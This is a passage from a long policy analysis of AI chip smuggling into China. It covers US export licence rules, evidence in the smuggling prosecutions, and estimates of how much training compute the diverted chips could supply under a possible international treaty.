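Chips lawfully in China raise a similar problem. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics. The January 2026 rule on such sales, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The licence file identifies the recipient, but only the recipient's records would show whether it had rented the chips to someone else.

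### What the November 2026 rule adds

The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries gives the US government more information, because sellers must now apply to BIS before the chips leave and name the buyer and intended use. The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so a local resale that used to be lawful without a licence may now be an offence. Any lawful resale should leave a record with BIS.

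Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. The list includes no serial numbers, so BIS would need the manufacturer's file to identify a particular server.

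The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA, so the Jakarta racks would be well over the limit. The rule adds together capacity at linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between several small buildings.

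The exporter now has to obtain and keep information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. This could be the rule's most useful change for investigators, because copies of records that used to exist only in Malaysia or Indonesia should end up in the files of an American company, where they can be subpoenaed. The copies would still be only as reliable as the foreign operator's answers.

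BIS also interprets its older rules broadly, claiming that they already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that bought them indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Lawyers had told The Wall Street Journal that the Jakarta deal complied with the rules. If INF rents most of that building's capacity, BIS might now disagree, and the rental contract would become evidence of a breach.

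The new records will be much less complete for hardware already in the region. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving them, according to A&O Shearman. Some may apply, which would give BIS its first account of those arrangements from the operators. Others may end the contracts or ignore the deadline. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers. Since the same chips can train a language model, an investigator would need the operator's job logs to check whether the exemption applies.

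### Asking another government for its files

To get records that are still abroad, prosecutors usually use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which two states collect evidence for each other's criminal cases. An American prosecutor drafts a request that describes the suspected crime and the records wanted. The Justice Department sends it to a designated office in the other country, often the attorney general's, which checks it against local law. That office may need a court order to make a bank or company hand over files. The records come back with a certificate of authenticity so that an American court can admit them.

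Requests can stall at any of these points. A prosecutor who doesn't know which bank the buyer used may have too little detail for a court order. Many treaties let a state refuse a request if the conduct wouldn't be a crime under its own law, which is an obstacle where local law doesn't enforce American export rules. Fraud and forgery charges help because lying to a supplier is a crime almost everywhere. The other government may also hold back files until its own investigation ends, and the bank's customer may challenge the order in court. By the time the documents arrive, the buyer may have closed the company and moved the servers.

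Getting a suspect from abroad can be harder than getting documents. Steven Chang, the former manager charged in the Super Micro case, lives in Taiwan and remains at large, according to EconoTimes. The United States and Taiwan have a legal assistance agreement but no extradition treaty.

The Tech Portal repeats reports that the US government hid tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. A tracker could show investigators that a box had left Malaysia even if Malaysian customs did not help them, but a smuggler who repacked the servers might leave the tracker behind in the old box.

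An accusing state in a treaty dispute couldn't count on getting records through legal assistance treaties, because these normally cover criminal investigations. Many also forbid the receiving state to use the evidence for another purpose without permission. The United States might therefore hold Malaysian bank records that it could show to a jury in Los Angeles but not to an international court unless Malaysia consented. Malaysia would have to make that decision knowing that China is its largest trading partner.

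The United States can pressure a reluctant government. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) reports that since October 2022 BIS has treated a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate with inspections as grounds for blacklisting the company concerned. Under the November 2026 rule, Washington may also take measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats might produce the customs entries and leases that an accusing state needs. But the accused state could then argue that the transit country had chosen which records to release to protect its own trade, and a court would want to see the complete series, including the months in which nothing suspicious happened.

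## What the criminal courts have decided, and what they did not have to decide

Before a Malaysian customs entry or an Indonesian lease can help convict a defendant at trial in the United States, a judge must admit it as evidence and a jury must believe it. Few of the chip cases have gone to trial. A December 2026 EconoTimes round-up of five American cases mentions guilty pleas and judgments but no jury verdict. Much of what the courts have decided therefore comes from cases in which the defendants chose not to contest the charges.

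### Outcomes up to December 2026

Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to KEDT, the US Attorney in Houston called this the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case but dated it to November. A district judge can accept a plea weeks after a magistrate judge hears it, which may explain the difference. A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026, but reports on the case from June 2026 don't mention a sentence.

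Reports also differ on when Willy Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty. The Indian Express says only that it was a Thursday. Tom's Hardware reported the plea soon after Greg Lui's arrest on 1 October 2026 and still expected Liaw's trial to start "this coming Nov. 2", so Sun must have pleaded in October, most likely on the 8th. EconoTimes refers to a "Nov. 12 plea agreement", which may be when the document was filed or made public. That would fit with Tom's Hardware describing the terms of any cooperation as undisclosed and EconoTimes later describing Sun's duty to testify.

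Liaw is free on a $5 million bond and is now due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Judges often wait to sentence a cooperating witness until he has testified, because prosecutors can then ask for a shorter sentence in return for his help.

The sentence of a year and a day that Clough reported in June 2026 came from the federal district that covers Los Angeles. That district's US Attorney's Office charged Geng and Yang of ALX Solutions, so the defendant may be one of them, but this is unconfirmed. The extra day makes the defendant eligible for good-behaviour credit, which federal law gives only on sentences longer than a year, and full credit would allow release after about ten months. Yuan faces up to 20 years if a jury in Houston convicts him, according to Covering Katy News.

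No verdict or plea had been reported in the other American cases, including the one in Tampa. The Los Angeles Times reported that prosecutors filed Lui's indictment on 29 September 2026, with one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. In May 2026, Zheng, Kelly and English faced only a complaint, and the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

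Press accounts can misstate the stage a case has reached. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* describes Geng and Yang as already on trial, when prosecutors had only recently filed a complaint. A state citing these cases would need to check the docket, the court's list of filings and hearings.

### How the records get before a jury

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and used to prove that its contents are true, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Several exceptions admit most procurement records, each with conditions.

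Courts usually admit invoices, delivery records and bank statements as business records. The company must have made the record at about the time of the event, from information supplied by someone who knew about it, and must make and keep such records as a regular practice. An employee can testify to this in court or certify it in writing, and the defence can argue that the source is untrustworthy. A certificate for foreign records must come from someone who would face punishment under local law for lying in it, so a Malaysian bank's cooperation matters even when investigators already have a copy of its files.

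The exception doesn't cover everything in a company's files. Lenovo's staff knew what they had sold to Hsu, but they had only his word for who would use the chips. Prosecutors can still show jurors his end-user statement, because they are using it to prove that he lied, not that the user was American. The same reasoning covers the export declarations for "adapters". A false document can therefore be easier to show a jury than a true one, which needs an exception to the hearsay rule.

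A prosecutor also has to prove that no export licence existed. Prosecutors usually do this with a certificate from the Commerce Department that an official searched the licence records and found none. If the defendant objects in time, the official has to come to court and answer questions about the search.

Messages raise different problems. A forensic examiner can certify that a copy of a phone's contents matches the original by comparing hashes, short codes that are calculated from the data and change if anyone alters it. Prosecutors then need evidence that the defendant used the account, such as a selfie or a reference to his own travel plans. If the messages are in Chinese, a qualified translator has to translate them into English. The defence can offer a competing translation, and jurors decide which to believe. Small differences in wording can change how many chips a message appears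 to refer to, as with the "14 cards" in Houston.

A defendant's own messages are admissible against him. A co-conspirator's messages are too, if that person wrote them during the conspiracy and to further it. The judge must first find it more likely than not that the conspiracy existed and that both people belonged to it, and can't base that finding on the disputed message alone.

This rule could make the Lui case harder to prove, because the case relies on an alleged co-conspirator's email to a Malaysian official. If the writer was asking the official for help with the shipments, the email furthered the scheme and jurors can probably read it. If he was reporting the scheme or answering an official inquiry, a judge might exclude it. Prosecutors would then need the writer's testimony or an onward shipping record. An accusing state that counted chip arrivals from such emails would face the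 same problem, whatever rules of evidence its tribunal used.

Records can also remain in evidence when a court excludes a defendant's statements. In the trade-secret case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, FBI agents questioned him for three hours in an unmarked vehicle without respecting his rights to silence and a lawyer. MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025) reports that the judge excluded his statements but kept the evidence from his phone and computers because he had given up his passwords voluntarily.

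### Proving intent from messages

Besides producing the records, prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted wilfully, which in an export case means he knew his conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A false invoice may show that someone lied without showing why. The complaint against Zheng, Kelly and English describes unusually direct evidence of wilfulness, though its contents are still allegations.

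*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes more than a dozen exchanges from the court records. Kelly allegedly set up a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" in May 2023 to organise the purchase of thousands of servers. The three used the group to discuss what the chips would sell for in China and how to persuade sellers' compliance staff that the users were in Thailand. English allegedly placed the October 2023 order for 750 servers. One seller's compliance checks stopped it, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. According to The Daily Signal, the complaint says that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal investigators.

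In March 2024, Kelly sent Zheng a draft pitch on WeChat for recruiting people who could find buyers or customers willing to act as a front company. Zheng replied 28 minutes later: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He added that such references would draw the US government's attention to an "embargo" violation. When Kelly said they had already shared these details with others, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

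The word "embargo" matters most here because with it Zheng allegedly gave a legal reason for keeping the customer's country quiet, whereas a trader might otherwise do so to stop competitors from stealing the customer. Jurors could infer that he knew the sales were unlawful, and that Kelly knew it too once he had read the reply. The exchange is weaker evidence against English, who wasn't part of it, and prosecutors would have to use it against him as a co-conspirator's statement. His own words concern the false papers. When Kelly praised another company's convincing website and financial records, English allegedly answered, "I fake [sic] these weeks ago."

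The dates help the defence a little. The Daily Signal reports that the attempted purchases had apparently collapsed by February 2024, a month before Zheng's warning. A message from March doesn't prove what he knew the previous October, so prosecutors would want earlier messages on the same subject. The chip model also matters, because the group discussed A800s as well as A100s and H100s. Nvidia had designed the A800 to fall below the 2022 limits so that it could sell the chip in China, and a plan to send A800s there could have been lawful until the October 2023 rules took effect.

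Even if a jury convicted all three defendants on this evidence, a state accusing another of having undeclared compute could not add any chips to its count, because neither order went through. The 600 servers with restricted chips would have held about 4,800 chips, at eight per server. The messages would prove a plan and knowledge that it was illegal.

### The Houston trial and the White House papers

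In the Houston case, a change in American policy complicated the question of intent. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025. Hours later, President Trump wrote on social media that he would let Nvidia ship H200s to vetted customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Gong and Yuan had allegedly helped to smuggle H200s, among other models.

Lawyers for one of the two men argued that information about Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material on the policy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors must normally disclose material useful to the defense if the prosecution team, which includes the investigators, holds it. Hoyt counted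 the president as part of that team, writing that the president and the Justice Department "together … represent the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes" the defendants. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if the department refused to hand over the material.

The department asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the communications were privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. On 15 June, the day the trial was due to start, he postponed it and withdrew the demand in the last paragraph of the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). His chambers gave no new date.

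The withdrawal seems right on the question of knowledge, because Gong and Yuan couldn't have relied in May 2025 on White House papers they had never seen. The papers might have helped if they showed that the government had already dropped the licence requirement, but prosecutors say nobody had licensed these exports, and a president's private plans wouldn't amount to a licence. Trump's policy also covers only vetted customers, so even now it wouldn't obviously permit a shipment under a false brand name to an undisclosed buyer.

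Prosecutors may still have trouble with jurors who wonder why the defendants should go to prison for exporting a chip that the government now allows Nvidia to sell. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments hadn't changed the policy in force at the time. She also thought the White House's public direction of the department had made the judge's original order less surprising.

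If Hoyt had dismissed the case, no court would have ruled on where the relabelled boxes went. Neither such a dismissal nor an acquittal for lack of intent would prove that the chips never arrived, though an accused state might present either as proof.

### What one person's plea establishes about another

Before accepting a guilty plea, the judge must find a factual basis for it. But the prosecution and defense agree on the written account of the facts, and they may leave out a disputed quantity or a buyer's name if the charge doesn't depend on it.

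Jurors can't normally treat one person's plea as evidence that someone else is guilty. If Sun testifies against Liaw, the jury will probably hear about his plea and the possible reward for it, but the judge will tell them to consider this only in deciding whether to believe him. If he doesn't testify, prosecutors can't simply read out his admissions, because the Constitution gives Liaw the right to question the witnesses against him. They can't use the rule that admits co-conspirators' statements either, because it covers only statements that further the scheme, and a confession to prosecutors doesn't.

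All four of Sun's counts are for conspiracy, which requires at least two people. His plea therefore implies that at least one other person agreed to export the servers unlawfully. That person could be another broker or an executive at Company-1, so the plea doesn't settle whether Liaw knew.

Hsu and Hao Global both pleaded guilty in Houston, but their pleas give an investigator only one account, because Hsu owned the company. His account deserves weight where an independent record supports it. For the first 480 chips, the courier's record does so as far as Hong Kong. An accusing state that wanted to use Hsu's word for anything beyond that would have to ask how he knew, because a middleman may know who paid him without learning where the chips were installed.

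Pleas by established companies can be more informative because investigators can check the companies' staff and files. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million to settle with the Justice and Commerce Departments. It admitted in a plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive technology to a university in China. The US government believes that the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions, according to Gerut. Cadence knew about the transfer firsthand, but its plea is poor evidence for the government's assessment of what the university does in China.

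Outside the United States, an accused state would point out that Sun, who is under home detention, has not yet been sentenced. He also admitted to conspiring to obstruct justice, so a court would have good reason to look for supporting records made before anyone was arrested.

### The crime and the six steps

The table compares the six steps with the elements of an export crime, which are the facts prosecutors must prove to get a conviction. It covers charges of exporting chips without a licence, or of conspiring or attempting to do so.

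| Step of proof | Does a conviction require it? | How it may come up anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The goods were AI chips | Yes, or that the defendant planned to export controlled chips | Seller's records and seized hardware |
| They left under a false destination | No, an unlicensed export or an attempt is enough | False papers help to prove intent and may be a separate crime |
| They reached the accused state | No, but the intended destination matters because the licence rule depends on it | Waybills and messages about delivery |
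| A known number arrived | No | Sentencing and forfeiture |
| They are installed and running | No | Rarely, if a witness has seen them |
| The state is responsible | No | Officials' statements, or a charge such as economic espionage |

Prosecutors may present evidence on the later steps anyway, since jurors want to know the whole story. But a criminal jury normally returns only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count. If jurors convicted Liaw of conspiracy, an outsider couldn't tell whether they accepted that $510 million of servers had reached China or only that he had agreed to send some there.

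Forfeiture, the confiscation of property linked to a crime, can produce a more exact figure. In Tampa, the government wants to confiscate the 50 H200s from an export that agents stopped. Those chips are easy to count because the government has them, so they can't be part of a hidden stock in China. A state claiming that such a stock exists would need to count the 400 A100s that allegedly got through.

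A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant knew what he was doing, but a state trying to prove undeclared compute does not need that proof. Suppose a freight agent in Singapore sent 1,000 H100s to Shenzhen, believing that the boxes contained adapters. A criminal court should acquit him, but his shipping record would be as useful to the accusing state as a smuggler's. He might even be a better witness, because he would have no crime to hide.

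A conviction in Lui's case might settle little about state responsibility. According to the Los Angeles Times, the indictment alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government, but none of his three counts requires the buyer to be a government. Prosecutors could win by proving that he knowingly sent servers to any unlicensed customer in China. They may have documents that name a ministry or a state laboratory, but they wouldn't need to show them to a jury.

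### When a court did have to consider the Chinese state

The Ding case is a rare test of this last step, although it concerned stolen documents, not smuggled chips. Prosecutors accused Ding of taking thousands of pages of Google's confidential information on AI technology to benefit China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

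The theft and economic espionage counts both concerned the taking of trade secrets. For theft, prosecutors had to prove that Ding meant someone other than Google, such as his own start-up, to profit. For economic espionage, they also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and acquitted Ding of espionage. According to Atkins (2026), he found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft but didn't prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. A judge can overturn a guilty verdict in this way only if no reasonable jury could have found the charge proved, even after reading the evidence in the prosecution's favour. The government can still ask an appeals court to restore the verdict without a second trial.

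Chhabria had also limited the government's expert testimony on China. MLex's *US judge partially limits testimony from government expert* (2025) reports that he let the expert, Adam Segal, testify about China's government, economy and policies, but restricted what Segal could say about Ding himself. Jurors could learn why Beijing might want Google's technology, but prosecutors still had to connect that interest to Ding's intent.

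An accusing state would have a similar gap in its argument if it concluded that the Chinese government was involved because Chinese policy encourages companies to build up computing power and a Chinese company had bought smuggled chips. The company could have been acting for its own profit and hiding the purchase from everyone, including its regulators.

The comparison has limits, because the espionage charge depended on one man's state of mind and a treaty claim would not. The accuser might succeed by showing that officials controlled the buyer, or that they knew about the chips and left them out of the declaration, without proving that the smuggler had the government in mind. A purchase contract signed by a ministry could be enough, even if the broker who supplied the chips believed his customer was a private firm.

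## From purchase records to the size and use of a hidden cluster

A state accusing another of hiding AI chips would have to establish, at least roughly, how many chips arrived and whether anyone switched them on, neither of which a jury in a smuggling case needs to know. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors value the spring 2025 shipments to China at $510 million or more, but the public accounts don't give the number of chips. An outsider can estimate that number from the dollar value, and then estimate the largest model the chips could train, but each step adds error.

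### From dollars to chips

Two other cases give a price per chip. Hsu's agreements work out at about $22,900 per chip, and Lui's order for 27 servers, as the Los Angeles Times described it, works out at about $35,200 if each server held eight chips. $510 million would buy roughly 22,300 chips at Hsu's price and roughly 14,500 at Lui's.

Lui's price is the better guide because prosecutors are valuing complete servers, and the Hsu orders described in the published accounts were for baseboards alone. But Lui ordered more than a year before the spring 2025 shipments, and his order was for an older chip than some that the Super Micro group was shipping.

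*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, accounts for newer chips. It estimates that the full $2.5 billion of Super Micro purchases bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At that average price of about $31,000 a chip, the $510 million of spring shipments would be about 16,300 chips. Because a B200 is much faster than an H100, Epoch AI also converts each total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second. The 80,000 chips equal about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the spring shipments, in proportion, about 28,800.

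The spring shipments may have contained a larger share of B200s than the scheme as a whole, since the group moved to the newer chips once it could get them. At the Jakarta racks' price of about $43,000 a chip, $510 million would buy only about 11,800 B200s, but these would have the computing power of about 30,000 H100s. Treaty inspectors would therefore record a smaller stock than in Lui's case if they counted chips, but one twice as large if they measured computing power.

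An investigator also has to know which stage of the trade a price comes from. Epoch AI estimates that chips sell inside China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker handled an order for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. If prosecutors had based their $510 million figure on prices like that, it would represent only about 10,200 chips.

The Houston case allows a small check on estimating chip counts by dividing money by price. Prosecutors think $50 million of hardware reached China, which would be nearly 2,200 chips at Hsu's average price. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal gives the number as 1,776. The estimate is therefore nearly a quarter too high even with the defendant's own prices, perhaps because $50 million is a round number.

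### From chips to a training run

Researchers compare AI models by the total number of additions and multiplications used to train them. To estimate how many a group of chips could perform, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the time it runs.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for this work. It never sustains that speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Assuming 35 per cent of top speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the smaller count of chips gives:

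14,500 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations

The larger count, 22,300, gives about 6.0 × 10²⁵.

For scale, Cunningham (2026) estimates the computation used to train two recent Chinese models in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. He puts LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. To get this figure, he multiplies the model's roughly 48 billion parameters (adjustable values) active at any moment by the 35 trillion pieces of text in its training data, and then by six. For Kimi K3, a stronger model from the start-up Moonshot AI, he gets about 2.4 × 10²⁵, using Meituan's figure for the amount of text because Moonshot hasn't disclosed its own. Both estimates are below 10²⁶, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run.

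On these assumptions, 14,500 H100s could finish a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 55 days. But Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, because developers first train smaller experimental versions and later refine the finished one. At a fifth, the whole programme would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about nine months on the same chips.

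The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 14,500 H100s working together for 90 days.

| Assumption | Operations |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Hsu's price per chip (22,300 chips) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chinese resale price of $50,000 (10,200 chips) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| All B200s at about $43,000 (11,800 chips) | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| A fifth of the servers never arrive | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
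| Failures and restarts leave 40 to 75 per cent of the time productive | 1.6 to 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| The chips run for 180 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten buyers take equal shares | 0.39 × 10²⁵ each |

The range for productive time is the one Cunningham uses for large Huawei clusters, and Nvidia machines might do better. Even without the last row, the unfavourable assumptions together give about 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, while B200s running for 180 days would do about 16 × 10²⁵. The same $510 million could therefore pay for less computation than LongCat's or for well over the American reporting threshold. The range would be wider if more servers reached China than prosecutors specifically trace. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers did, because the indictment alleges that brokers diverted most of them.

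The last row matters most to an accusing state, because nobody has publicly shown that one user held all the chips. Epoch AI cites a New York Times report in which one Chinese vendor described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. If the 14,500 chips were sold in lots of 250, they would go to 58 buyers, and each buyer would need almost four years to match LongCat's training run.

But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and therefore recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Three such sites could hold all 14,500 chips. If the servers went to Alibaba, as the press has reported and Alibaba denies, the problem of scattered buyers would mostly disappear, because one company could connect its own sites.

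### Estimating a national total

Estimates of the total number of chips smuggled into China depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

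Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, 38 to 150 vendors in China each sell an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 per cent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that smugglers mainly used the first route, a 20 per cent chance that they used both, and a 5 per cent chance that the framework was wrong. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a spread of totals.

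Seventy vendors would sell about 14,000 chips a year at 17 a month each, and 840,000 at 1,000 a month each. Grunewald and Fist had reasonable evidence for the number of vendors, since Wall Street Journal reporters had found about 70 and verified 25 of them, but only a handful of reported deals from which to estimate volumes. In October 2023 their median estimate was that smugglers would take 12,500 chips into China in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. By June 2025 their median was 11 times higher, mostly because journalists had reported much larger deals.

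Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much AI compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first starts from alleged cases of diversion and adjusts for false allegations and undetected schemes, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's total compute, and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

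The agreement between the two sides is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share some cases and the Chinese side borrows much of its method from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a third estimate, 452,000, but its analyst also started from the CNAS figure. The three estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but they all rest partly on the same few press investigations.

### Why the known cases don't scale up

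Estimates of total smuggling based on known cases depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. The alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators detect 25 per cent of smuggling, the true figure would be about 1.1 million. At 80 per cent it would be about 350,000, and at 10 per cent about 2.8 million. Epoch AI treats all three rates as plausible. The 25 per cent rate draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

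Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for almost nine-tenths of the list, so a mistake about either could change the total by more than all the other cases combined. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China or in a warehouse Nvidia never visited, or one of the counts might be wrong. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Epoch AI allows for any number from zero to 50,000. Multiplying this entry by four would treat one unexplained difference between inventories as evidence of three more elsewhere.

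Adding up cases can also count the same chips twice. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of chips entered China between April and July 2025. The $510 million of Super Micro servers left within that period, so some or all of them may be in both figures.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, counted only what the documents explicitly state. It found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in about six months. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. An accusing state might still prefer the 56 chips to Epoch AI's 660,000 as evidence, because an inspector could ask a named university to produce its chips.

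A third kind of estimate compares trade records, so it doesn't depend on detected cases. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 90,000 chips at Lui's price. A smuggler has to lie to the American seller and perhaps to Malaysian customs, but has less reason to lie to Chinese customs because reselling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China.

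The accused state would find this comparison unusually hard to dismiss because half of the data is its own. But the two countries may record the same goods differently. Customs offices often list imports by country of manufacture and exports by next stop, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. The category also includes ordinary servers without AI chips. Investigators would need the individual entries, with models and weights, to tell which explanation accounts for a gap.

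### Legal chips and rented time

Even a perfect count of AI chips in China wouldn't show how many were smuggled, because it would include chips bought legally or made there. Nvidia could sell A800s and similar H800s in China until October 2023, and China bought nearly $18 billion of H20s, a later chip designed for its market, before the US restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The US government has approved more sales since December 2025, and Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own chips.

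Under a treaty, the accuser wouldn't need to prove smuggling if undeclared chips were found. But if it had only purchase records, the accused state could reply that it had already declared the smuggled servers under their present owner, and only serial numbers would show whether that was true.

Smuggling figures can also understate the compute that Chinese developers use, because they may leave out rented machines abroad, like those in Jakarta. Epoch AI's figures exclude these machines because the chips never entered China. Its *AI Chip Owners* has a similar limit for legal chips, since it tracks who owns them and not who uses them, and most leading AI developers train on machines that somebody else owns. If a Chinese model was trained on more compute than China had declared, the extra compute might therefore have come from rented servers in Malaysia instead of a hidden cluster in China.

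### Whether smuggled chips can form a cluster

Nvidia disputes that smuggled chips can support a serious data centre. In a statement quoted by The Wire China, the company called the idea "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and said it doesn't support or repair restricted products. In July 2025 it called smuggled data centres a "losing proposition", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Nvidia knows more than anyone about what its machines need, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer, because evidence of large-scale smuggling could lead Washington to restrict more of its markets. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, according to CyberScoop. Prosecutors have since charged several groups and obtained guilty pleas.

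The argument about repairs is weaker if the chips rarely break. At the removal rate of 0.45 per cent a year reported for one group of data-centre chips, a cluster of 14,500 would lose about 65 a year, and a buyer could keep spare servers. Other parts fail too, and running thousands of machines without the manufacturer's help would take extra time. But a smuggled server is a complete commercial product, so the buyer only has to connect and maintain it. Chinese companies with large legal Nvidia clusters already have engineers who can do that.

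Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like the Houston one were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that frontier development needs. He thought smaller quantities might still go to research institutions or to military users who run simulations. The worked example supports his point about the largest clusters, since 14,500 to 22,300 chips are at most about a fifth of 100,000. Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap with American cloud companies.

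Neither objection would clear a state accused of breaking a treaty. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would prohibit a run the size of LongCat's, which 14,500 H100s could match in a little over three weeks on the starting assumptions. The same chips would need about 230 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶, and Heim's doubts would then carry more weight. The parties would have to agree on the limit before anyone could say whether the Super Micro servers were enough to break it.

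### The DeepSeek allegation

The most specific public claim about the use of banned chips concerns the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond, according to the Reuters report, which Arab News carried.

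The official spoke anonymously and refused to say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The report gives no chip count, purchase record, photograph or serial number. The government may have had strong intelligence that it didn't want to reveal, but an outsider can't tell that apart from a weak inference. The official also said Washington expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. That may well be true, but it means a model without such signs wouldn't count against the allegation.

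An earlier report partly supports the official's claim. In December 2025, The Information reported that smugglers had obtained Blackwell chips for DeepSeek through countries where Nvidia could sell them. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were installed in data centres there, and once the server suppliers had inspected them, the machines were dismantled and shipped to China. This account also relies on unnamed sources, and it doesn't identify the countries. The official's information might have come from the same people, so the two reports may not be independent.

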